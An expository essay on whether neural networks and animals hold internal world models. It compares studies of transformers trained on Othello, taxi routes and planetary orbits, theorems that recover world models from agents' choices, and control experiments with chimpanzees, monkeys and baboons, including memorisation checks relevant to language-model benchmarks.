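A system can predict valid next steps with little information about the problem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified form of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

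They therefore used a stricter test, based on the idea that two histories leading to the same state must allow the same continuations. If s₁ and s₂ are two lists of directions, and C(s) is the set of all valid ways to continue after s, then

if state(s₁) = state(s₂), then C(s₁) = C(s₂)

Suppose two taxis leave the same corner of a regular grid for the same destination. One drives a block east and then a block north, and the other drives a block north and then a block east, so both reach the same new corner. A street leads east from there, but none leads north. Both taxis may be able to continue "east, north", but neither can continue "north, east". If a network allows "north, east" after one route and rules it out after the other, it is treating one corner as two different places. It can't be using a single consistent map, even if both taxis usually reach their destination.

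The network trained on shortest routes treated matching histories alike in only 10% of cases. Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks on detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random valid direction, and the network had to continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Routes in the training data | Same continuations after matching histories | No detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
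|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, with street lengths varied at random | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A network trained on efficient journeys was in the same position as Rb before the hole moved. Its rules worked as long as the taxi stayed on the kind of route it had seen, but they failed after a few unexpected turns. The third network trained on random journeys, which included streets and situations that an efficient driver avoids. It also trained on 91 million journeys, compared with 2.9 million for the first network, but the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the second network had 31 million journeys and did even worse than the first.

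The third network handled detours almost perfectly, yet it still treated matching histories differently half the time. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random mistakes to true routes at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. So a network can pass a fairly demanding transfer test without a consistent map, just as the crows solved the trap-table apparently without knowing what the base of a trap does.

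The same tests complicate the Othello result. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained one network on championship games and another on artificially generated games. The network trained on artificial games did well on the stricter test. It also played almost perfectly after the experimenters forced it to deviate from its chosen moves, while the network trained on championship games failed immediately. Whether an Othello network has a model of the board therefore depends on which of the two is being discussed.

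### Kepler, Newton and five laws of gravity

A street map represents places, but a physical law also has to cover situations that have never occurred. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, show that even perfect prediction may not identify a law. Suppose that something pulls a planet towards a centre, and r is the planet's distance from it. Compare two possible laws for the planet's acceleration:

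acceleration = 1 / r² (gravity)

acceleration = r (a pull like that of a spring)

At a distance of 1, gravity and the spring law both give an acceleration of 1. If the planet starts there at the right speed, it moves in the same circle under both laws, so even an endless recording without errors could not show which was true. But a single changed experiment can separate explanations that fit the original equally well. If someone holds the planet still at a distance of 2 and lets go, its acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring law.

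A collection of differently shaped orbits does contain the missing information, because the planets pass through distances at which the two laws disagree. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on such a collection would learn the law. They compared the task to the step from Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, to Isaac Newton, whose law of gravity explained why. They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sets of orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

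They then used an "inductive bias probe", which measures a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The experimenters fine-tune the network, training it a little more on a small new task, and look at how it generalises to cases outside that task. The probes described so far instead read facts from activations.

In Othello, for example, the experimenters assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every possible board. They show the network some lists of moves with the labels of the resulting boards, then have it label other lists. If the network generalises by board, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same label, even if that label is wrong. Over many such tasks, lists that lead to different boards should also often get different labels. The network gets a separate score for each of these two patterns, and 1 is a perfect score.

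A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures, so learning the game had not made the network more likely to generalise according to the board position.

For the planets, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is

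F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The experimenters used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all of them wrong. Two were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

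When a comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time. The strange formulas show that no simple law fitted the network's behavior, which changed from one sample to the next. They are probably not rules that the network was following, because a program of this kind always returns a formula.

### Was it the network or the design?

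In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how the experimenters had set up the transformer. Liu's team made three changes to the setup.

For the original network, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, represented by a list of numbers that started out random. Before training, neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. In the network's representation of space, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues first changed the input to give the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

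Using ordinary numbers caused a new problem. To predict a whole orbit, the network uses each prediction as the input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size.

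The network did not represent force very precisely. When it could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, but they recovered properties of the whole ellipse, such as the lengths of its long and short axes, with an R² of about 0.998. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, which is closer to Kepler's description of an orbit's shape than to Newton's calculation of motion from force.

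The third change was to let the network see only the last two positions. The R² for force rose to 0.999, and for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term bends the path towards the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse to the orbit, so the network has to compute the bend that the force causes.

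So transformers can represent gravitational force, and the original failure is not inherent to neural networks. But Liu and colleagues got this result by choosing a restriction that suits Newton's law, and they knew which quantity to look for. The restriction also made long predictions worse, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a network only for accurate prediction therefore favors Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law.

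Their test was also easier in that all their planets orbited a sun of the same strength, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses, so the new network never had to learn the effect of mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, so their result doesn't show that the network would apply the information it encoded about force to a new task.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the fine-tuning instead. They reran the orbit experiment and applied linear probes to the network without training it any further. The results followed the inverse-square law closely, with a correlation above 0.90 on unfamiliar systems, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made the network discard quantities that change during an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass.

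This fits the earlier study, where three of the five wrong laws that Vafa and colleagues found contain a mass but no distance. Internò and colleagues may therefore have explained where some of those laws came from.

Internò and colleagues' diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the one in *From Kepler to Newton*, which says that the network represented position too poorly to calculate a force. Both might still be right, because they examined different stages of the network's computation. Liu and colleagues measured the map of positions in the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens, while Internò and colleagues probed activations that the network computes from them later. The network might improve a poor map between those stages.

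If Internò and colleagues are right, Vafa and colleagues' network still failed to generalise to forces in a Newtonian way, but that failure does not show that it had learned nothing Newtonian. A small amount of further training can destroy information in a network or leave it unused, so whether a network fails after fine-tuning depends partly on the fine-tuning.

A network of another design also found Kepler's regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network trained on simulated positions and velocities, with no labels for physical quantities. Its activations contained frequencies that matched Kepler's law for how often a planet goes round:

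frequency ∝ a^(−3/2)

where a is half the length of the ellipse. The measured exponent was −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of the law. This is impressive, but it is a regularity of orbits and would not tell anyone what happens to a dropped cup.

### What a mistake can show

Buckner contrasts two ways of studying animal minds. Most researchers look for a decisive success. They design a task meant to require the ability in question, try to rule out simpler solutions, and credit the animal with the ability if it passes. Povinelli's group looks for failures instead. It gives a few chimpanzees harder and harder versions of a task in order to find a kind of problem they can't solve.

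Failures are at least as hard to interpret as successes. In 2008 Daniel Hanus and Josep Call hid food in one of two cups on a balance beam. Chimpanzees searched the lower cup on their first trial, as if they knew the food had pushed it down. Povinelli's group then put a grape in one cup and a heavier piece of lead in the other. Their chimpanzees kept choosing the lower cup for 16 trials, although they kept finding lead. Povinelli concluded that they were following a simple rule to search low. But Buckner points out that in all the earlier trials only one cup had held anything. A chimpanzee that understood weight might have assumed this was still true.

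Buckner prefers to explain errors rather than just count them. In one of Povinelli's experiments, chimpanzees watched three people struggle to push and pull a heavy box. They then had to choose between boxes with food on top, where a heavy box was a bad choice because a chimpanzee could not move it alone. All but one chose the heavy box on the first trial. They did very badly, but chimpanzees that had learned nothing from the demonstration would probably have split more evenly. They had hooted and hollered throughout the demonstration, and Buckner wonders whether they thought the people were fighting over the box because it was valuable.

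Neilands and colleagues call their approach "signature testing". They work out in advance which mistakes each explanation predicts and then look for those mistakes. A crow that drops light blocks as readily as heavy ones gives more information than one that merely fails to get the food, because one explanation predicts that mistake and another rules it out.

Vafa and colleagues found an equally informative error in Othello. They fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board that resulted from a list of moves. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict a legal move but had lost some of the rest. On the tasks with random labels, the networks also gave more similar answers to different boards if those boards allowed the same moves.

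The pattern of mistakes suggests that the networks have a record of the board that is accurate mainly where the next move depends on it. Neither the share of legal moves nor the share of correct boards would have revealed this, since the networks appear to know the board when judged by legal moves but not when judged by correct boards.

The crows may have failed with the two holes for a similar reason. In their earlier problems, avoiding the hole was always enough to avoid the trap, so they never had to look at the base. Likewise, the taxi network trained on shortest routes never had to recover from a wrong turn. In each case, the learner missed a distinction that had not affected its success before.

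Such errors do not prove that a concept is missing altogether. Buckner mentions an experiment in which undergraduates judged whether simple algebraic equations were valid. Even those with high scores were influenced by the spacing between the symbols, which does not affect validity. By a strict standard they would not understand algebra, but most people would say they understand it and sometimes judge by appearances.

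## Could any test of behaviour settle the question?

Povinelli spent years devising modified problems for chimpanzees, then concluded that no problem of this kind can show whether an animal has higher-order concepts. Povinelli and Henley support this conclusion with an experiment that had gone unpublished for years and dozens of others they thought had the same flaw.

### Seven chimpanzees and a rope

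The apes were Candy and her six companions from Povinelli's earlier work. They were about twenty years old and had taken part in hundreds of studies. In this one, food sat on a wooden block at the far end of a table. The block could slide towards the ape along a channel, and it had an upright peg that a tool could catch.

Each ape had twelve trials with each of three tools. One was a hook, which the apes already knew how to use. Another was a rope tied into a loop, which the experimenter laid around the peg with the near end within reach. The last was an untied rope of the same length, laid around the peg with both ends in front of the ape. Pulling both ends together brought the block closer. Pulling only one end drew the rope around the peg until the other end was out of reach, and the ape usually lost the food.

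No ape failed with the hook or the loop. With the untied rope, two of the seven succeeded on the first trial and one on the second. Five pulled both ends on the fourth trial, and at least five did so on every later trial.

Judging the apes by their first trial would have been misleading. Jadine, one of the two that succeeded on it, began by pulling one end and caught the other just in time. Only Mindy took both ends straight away, but she was one of the two weakest apes overall and ended up pulling a single end on seven of her other eleven trials.

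An ape that solves the problem after two or three failures may seem to understand that the rope must tighten around the peg to pass on the force of the pull. Povinelli and Henley reply that the ape only had to notice that the block stayed put when it pulled one length and moved when it pulled two. Most of the apes also came to grab both lengths of the loop, even though one was enough, so they may have learned a single habit for both ropes.

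### Why more variations would not help

Povinelli and Henley think the same reply works against every experiment that measures how well or how quickly animals master physical objects. Their argument has four premises:

1. Higher-order representations require first-order ones, but not the reverse. An animal cannot think about force passing along a rope unless it can perceive ropes and keep track of them, but it can do that without any idea of force. Evidence that it thinks about force is therefore evidence that it keeps track of ropes, while evidence that it keeps track of ropes is not evidence that it thinks about force. This is the asymmetric dependency.
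2. A test has to be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet strange enough that familiarity cannot explain success.
3. No theory says how strange is strange enough, so experimenters rely on intuition.
4. Fast learning does not help, because a "trial" is the experimenter's unit and may not be the animal's. An ape may learn continuously as it watches the far end of the rope slide away, so a single failed trial could contain many lessons.

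They conclude that no such experiment can give strong evidence of higher-order thinking. Even seven perfect first trials would not have provided it, because these apes had played with loops and lengths of rope every day in their enclosure.

An animal's history also includes its evolution. In 2011 Schrauf and Call let apes pull up containers on ropes, some with food and some empty. The apes tended to finish pulling up the heavier containers, which held the food, but did worse when a colour marked the right one. Povinelli and Henley agree that the apes found weight easier to use than colour, but attribute this to an evolved sensitivity to the effort of lifting. Henley raised the same possibility in 2020 about the crows that had watched objects in front of a fan.

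A reviewer of the rope paper proposed a harder case. A peanut lies at the bottom of a narrow, dry tube fixed to the wall, and the ape can get it only by filling the tube with water from its mouth. The reviewer suggested that an ape that did this with no experience of such a tube would have to understand floating.

Povinelli and Henley reply that the ape may spit simply to make something touch the peanut, as it would with a stick if it had one. Captive apes already know that spitting water at visitors makes them jump. In the original experiment, orangutans took nine minutes on average to spit into the tube for the first time, and later spits came faster and faster. In a follow-up, at least one chimpanzee solved the problem by urinating into the tube.

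Povinelli also objects to defending these experiments as at least consistent with higher-order thinking. Observations of wild apes are consistent with it too, but experimenters usually reject them as evidence because simpler abilities could explain them. If consistency were enough, those observations would have sufficed and the experiments would have been unnecessary.

### How strong is the argument?

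The asymmetric dependency is hard to dispute, but it does not show that first-order representations are enough to explain what an animal does. Suppose that apes with higher-order concepts would pass some test 90% of the time, and apes without them 10% of the time. A pass would be good evidence that an ape had the concepts, even though every ape that passed would also have first-order representations.

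The argument is strong because nobody knows these percentages. Without a theory of what first-order thinking can and cannot do, experimenters cannot say how likely an ape without higher-order concepts is to pass. This is a serious objection to the existing experiments, but it supports "not yet" better than the "never" in the rope paper's title.

Povinelli and Henley partly accept this. They want psychologists to stop testing animals for higher-order thinking for now and study adult humans instead. If prompting people to think about force, for instance, changed how quickly or accurately they handled simple objects, researchers could look for the same pattern in animals. They warn that the prompting might make people slower or less accurate.

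Michael Tomasello and Josep Call complained in 2006 that explanations like Povinelli's are ad hoc, meaning that their defenders invent a new one for each new result. Povinelli and Henley answer that their one claim covers every experiment of this type, including those not yet designed. This answers the charge, but they also say that first-order reasoning could have explained any result of the rope experiment, so the experiment could not have counted against them either.

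The philosopher Kristin Andrews called the first-order account of how chimpanzees understand each other "shifting sand". Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, agreed that the account specifies what chimpanzees do not represent, but not which connections they can make among the things they do represent. Povinelli and Henley reply that they have described the human mind in detail and that their critics have not. But experimenters need to know where an animal should fail if it lacks what humans have, and they can't get that from a description of the human mind.

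Sober also tried to design an experiment that would avoid the problem. It tested whether chimpanzees know what people can see and hear, but the same logic applies to whether they understand physical causes. A chimpanzee reaches for food in a chamber where a person may snatch it away. In one task it chooses between an opaque and a transparent tunnel, and in the other between a silent and a noisy trapdoor. The tasks look different, but an animal that understood that the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor both help it avoid being noticed should see what the tasks have in common.

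Andrews objected that this did not avoid the problem, and Sober conceded that the tasks might not differ enough, since both involve reaching for food near a person. He still hoped the paired-task format would prove useful. Povinelli and Henley think the tasks have an obvious visible link, because in both the person turns around and takes the food. A captive chimpanzee has also had many chances to learn that people turn towards noises, so it could choose the silent trapdoor without any idea of what people know.

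For many years Povinelli believed that behaviour could settle the question if the tasks were varied enough. He used to say that a chimpanzee would show it had concepts of colour and shape if it could cope with two infinitely large sets of different-looking tasks, one about colour and one about shape. He no longer thinks even this would be enough.

Salay (2022), in *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge*, agrees that tool problems cannot reveal higher-order thinking but accuses Povinelli and Henley of a double standard. They take it as obvious that humans have higher-order representations and want to use human behaviour as the benchmark for animals. Yet by their own reasoning, people might also manage with first-order responses. Salay thinks people do, with help from external tools such as words.

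This is a fair objection. When Povinelli and Henley say that humans "manifestly" have these abilities, they are presumably thinking of what people say and write about gravity, as well as how they handle ropes. But talking and writing are behaviour too. Anyone who counts them as evidence for people has to explain why they do not count for a language model, which can also explain what gravity has to do with the Moon. If they are excluded for both, the argument leaves no behavioural evidence that anyone has higher-order concepts.

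### The same problem with networks

A similar argument applies to networks. A lookup table could reproduce any finite record of behaviour. If a network answers a thousand questions correctly, a table with a thousand entries would have given the same answers.

Choosing the questions at random after training makes a table much less plausible. If a table covered half of all possible questions, the chance that it covered twenty questions picked at random would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. But this does not rule out heuristics, because a heuristic covers far more cases than the learner has seen. Rb's distance rule works in every tube with the hole in the middle, including tubes Rb never came across.

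Familiarity is also a problem when testing large language models, whose training text corresponds to the chimpanzees' twenty years with ropes. A puzzle can be new to the person who wrote it and still closely resemble thousands of examples in that text. Searching for exact copies is fairly easy, but there is no agreed way to decide how much similarity is too much.

AI researchers have one advantage over Povinelli, who could not raise a chimpanzee without its evolutionary past. They can train a small network themselves and know everything in its training data, as Vafa and colleagues did with taxi journeys.

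### A model recovered from choices

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that behaviour can nonetheless reveal a great deal. Both answer an old question in AI, which is whether an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and a machine could just react to it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals cannot avoid learning how its environment works. They make these assumptions:

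- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions.
- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these chances never change.
- The agent accepts goals made of sub-goals in a given order, including either-or goals such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". In the same situation with the same goal, it always acts in the same way.
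- For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0, the agent is perfect. If δ is 0.5, it may do only half as well as a perfect agent.

Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate p just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. The error is at most

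√( 2 × p × (1 − p) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )

so the estimate improves as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals.

Suppose a robot pushes food along a slippery tube. The food comes out 70% of the time and otherwise falls into a trap, and the tube refills after every push. An observer wants to work out the 70% figure without asking the robot or looking inside it.

The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can switch on a red light and then get the food out at most k times in ten pushes, or it can switch on a blue light and then get the food out more than k times in ten. Every push has to be the same, so the robot can't fail on purpose. The choice of light shows which option the robot treats as more promising. The observer repeats this with different values of k.

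| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Choice of a perfect robot | Choice of a robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red | Red |

The perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 7, so the observer estimates p as 7/10, which is exactly right here. The less reliable robot may choose the worse option when that option's chance is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

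Ten pushes correspond to a goal with 21 sub-goals, and the formula then guarantees an error of at most about 0.2, even for the less reliable robot. With 1,000 pushes, the maximum error falls to about 0.02. The observer can recover a complete set of probabilities for the environment by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this cannot work for an agent that only pursues immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state, but not how likely. If every action had the same chance of success, all would be equally good, and we could learn nothing from the agent's choices. The usual trap-tube test is close to this case, because the animal makes one important choice and the experimenter learns only which end it preferred.

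They tried a simplified version of the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With a maximum goal length of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked well on average.

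These agents, however, were built to learn a model of their environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### Causes that the agent cannot see

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), concerns causes more directly. It applies to an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet, that does not affect the environment. Someone intervenes in the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value. The agent knows which intervention took place and has to decide well without further training.

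Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. If the agent has no regret after any such intervention, or any random mixture of interventions, then its decisions are enough to work out the causal structure and probabilities of every variable that influences the reward, including those the agent cannot observe. The result holds for almost all decision tasks, and the only exceptions are finely tuned ones. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may go undetected.

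The method again looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine an unreliable lamp that lights 80% of the time when its switch is on. With probability m someone turns the switch on, and otherwise someone removes the bulb. The agent knows m and bets on whether the lamp is lit, winning the same amount for either correct answer. The chance that the lamp is lit is 0.8 × m, so a perfect agent starts betting on "lit" when

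0.8 × m = 0.5

which gives m = 0.625. An observer who sees only the bets can divide 0.5 by 0.625 and recover the 80%. This number describes what happens when someone turns the switch on, not merely how often the switch and the light go together.

The two theorems require different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent that has to cope with interventions must know which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment need not, because either answer may fit the same probabilities. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there immediately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

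### Does the agent represent the model?

These results are easy to overinterpret. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model that simulates environments for AI agents, cites the 2025 theorem as showing that general-purpose agents must have learned a world model, yet it also calls world modelling a missing piece in building such agents. Both claims can be true if today's agents are not general enough for the theorem to apply, or if they have the information but not in a form they can use to run a simulation.

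Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment. They do not claim that the agent uses such a model to plan, or that it knows in any deeper sense how its environment works.

A lookup table shows why the caution is necessary. A table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history meets the theorem's assumptions, and the observer could recover the 70% from it by the same method. But no entry contains that number, and the table never calculates it. The table therefore has no world model, even though an observer can extract one from its choices.

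The observer also has to do a lot of work to extract the model, setting one goal after another and finding where the choices change. Li and colleagues require probes to be simple, but the theorem doesn't require this of the observer's procedure.

Still, no real system could store that table, because there are far too many possible goals and histories. A network with limited memory has to compress the information, and a model of the environment is an efficient way to do it. A large set of heuristics might do it too, but the theorem implies that, to succeed at all the goals, the heuristics would together have to contain the same information about the environment as a model. Finding out which of the two a network uses requires looking at its activations.

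Researchers are trying to relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the case where an agent can't see the whole state of its surroundings, as real agents rarely can. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for similar theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

The theorems are less useful for animals. Nobody can give a chimpanzee an either-or goal about ten future pushes or tell a crow exactly what someone has done to a piece of apparatus. To apply either method, an experimenter would need another way to convey this information.

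Even an ape that met all the assumptions of the 2025 theorem would not refute Povinelli. The recovered model would list how often each visible state follows each action, and these are first-order relations. The 2024 theorem covers causes the agent cannot see, but only as variables in one particular environment. That theorem would not show that the agent saw a falling peanut and the orbiting Moon as two examples of gravity.

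## How do experimenters rule out misleading success and unfair failure?

A behavioural test can rule out particular explanations of what an animal did, even if no such test can prove that the animal has a concept of gravity. Experimenters do this with control conditions, versions of a task designed so that a rival explanation predicts a different result. Some controls can show that an animal succeeded without the understanding being tested, and others that it failed for reasons unrelated to its understanding.

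Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, is the standard warning about misleading success. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans could no longer answer correctly. He had been watching for small movements that people made when his tapping reached the right number, rather than doing the arithmetic himself.

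A network can pick up similar cues from its test materials, as the skin-lesion network did from rulers in the photographs. The equivalent control is to crop out the rulers and retest the network.

### Memorised answers

In a matching-to-sample task, an animal sees a symbol, called the sample, and has to choose the same symbol from two or more options. A high score seems to show that the animal understands "same". But *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes an easier way to get one. With two symbols, A and B, and the sample in the middle, there are only four possible displays:

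| Left option | Sample | Right option | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | Left |
| B | B | A | Left |
| A | B | B | Right |
| B | A | A | Right |

An animal can memorise these four answers without ever comparing two symbols.

Three chimpanzees that D. N. Farrer trained in the 1960s had done this on a larger scale. They seemed to be matching well, but when Farrer left out the sample, they still chose the right symbol. *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) reports that they had memorised 24 displays of four options each. *Position*, a 2025 paper that recommends the methods of animal research for testing language models, gives the number as 17. Leaving out the sample distinguishes memorising from matching, because an animal that was matching would have had to guess.

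Bruner and colleagues had the same problem with rhesus monkeys. They gave 21 monkeys the same 40 problems, each with two options. Eleven memorised the answers and ten learned to match the sample, and the two groups learned equally fast. One monkey with much more practice, on 200 problems with four options, got 98% right without seeing the samples.

The experimenters fixed this by showing every combination of symbols in random order, with each symbol serving as the correct answer and appearing in every position. None of the 13 monkeys trained this way from the start memorised the answers. The monkeys that had memorised earlier problems also switched to matching when they got the new ones, and became just as accurate as the others. Their earlier memorising therefore showed only that they had not needed to match, not that they were unable to.

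Memorising a few answers is enough to distort a score. If a learner knows a share m of the answers and guesses the rest from k options, its expected score is

m + (1 − m) / k

Bruner and colleagues point out that a monkey could memorise just 14 of 40 two-choice problems and still do significantly better than chance. If it guessed on the other 65%, it would get about 68% right overall. A language model that had memorised 35% of a four-choice test during training, and guessed the rest, would score about 51% instead of the 25% expected by chance.

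Testing a language model on problems that did not exist when it was trained is a more reliable check than searching its training data. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The models could not have memorised those answers, although they had no doubt trained on many similar problems.

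Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) also tried the equivalent of leaving out the sample. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, they gave four language models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests, but not the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. They found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, which takes some skill, though not the skill the test was supposed to measure.

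### New combinations

A learner that has memorised its training problems should fail on new ones, but experimenters disagree about how well a learner must do on new problems to pass the test. Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, set three conditions for saying that an animal has fully learned a concept such as "same". The test items must be new and must not resemble the training items. They must not be repeated, because the animal could learn the answers during the test. The animal must also do as well on them as it did in training.

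The last condition is strict. Suppose an animal gets 90% right in training and 70% on new items, where guessing would give 50%. It might be using the concept some of the time, or it might be relying on a vague resemblance to old items. Katz and colleagues call such results inconclusive and recommend training with more items to see whether the gap closes. *Position* reports a 2008 experiment in which pigeons trained on a matching task with 24 images memorised the answers, but those trained with up to 768 followed a rule.

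In a recent experiment on baboons, the mistakes were more informative than the overall score. *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* (2025) reports a task in which baboons had to match items sometimes by colour and sometimes by shape. When they had to match familiar items by colour, they were right 61% of the time. When the wrong option had a new colour or shape, they were right only 28% of the time. The researchers think the baboons had memorised the right response to each combination separately, and otherwise tended to pick whatever was new. A baboon that understood matching by colour would have had no reason to prefer a wrong option because it was new.

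### Causal and arbitrary cues

Another control compares two cues that predict food equally well. In one version of the task, the food causes the cue, as when food makes a cup heavy. In the other, the experimenter only pairs the cue with food. If an animal is only learning which cue goes with food, it should learn both cues at about the same rate.

The rope experiment in *Great Apes Use Weight as a Cue to Find Hidden Food* (Schrauf and Call, 2011) compared weight with a painted pattern as a cue to hidden food. Six of twelve apes chose the heavy container more often than chance within 16 trials, and nine chimpanzees with no experience of weight experiments did about equally well. Only one of those nine learned to use the pattern instead.

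Apes might find weight easier to notice than patterns. Schrauf and Call had evidence against this from an earlier experiment, in which apes had to hand over the correct one of two objects for a reward. Those that learned to choose by weight needed a median of 331 trials, compared with 64 for colour. So weight was harder to learn than colour when it had nothing to do with where the food was.

Hanus and Call (2011), in *Chimpanzee problem-solving*, used the same bottles to test weight and colour as cues to the location of juice. Eight chimpanzees searched for juice in five opaque bottles with taped lids that were hard to open. In the weight condition, the juice bottle weighed 570 grams and the other four were empty. In the colour condition, the others held water, so all five weighed the same, and only the juice bottle had a white mark. In a second experiment, seven other chimpanzees exchanged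 similar bottles for juice. The heavy bottle now contained gypsum, so its weight no longer indicated a drink inside.

The table shows how early, on average, the chimpanzees chose the right bottle. Random choice would give 3.

| Task | Cue | First trials | Last trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bottles to find juice | Weight | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Opening bottles to find juice | Colour | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Exchanging bottles for juice | Weight | 3.1 | 3.3 |
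| Exchanging bottles for juice | Colour | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Hanus and Call conclude that chimpanzees treat causal cues differently from arbitrary ones. Their second experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees do not learn about weight faster in every situation. But no group learned anything in that experiment, so it cannot show that weight and colour were equally easy. In the first experiment, the penalty for a mistake also differed between conditions, since a wrong bottle was empty in one and held water in the other. Povinelli's appeal to evolution still holds if apes evolved to attend to weight mainly when looking for food.

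The controls in the balance-beam experiment are harder for him to explain. Chimpanzees searched the lower of two cups when the food had apparently tipped the beam. Seed and colleagues report that they chose at random when the beam was fixed at a slope and when the experimenter pushed one end down by hand. The hand moved the cups to the same positions as the food did, so a preference for low cups, or for cups that move down, can't explain the results. Povinelli's chimpanzees did keep choosing the lower cup when it held lead, but that cup had still gone down because of what was in it.

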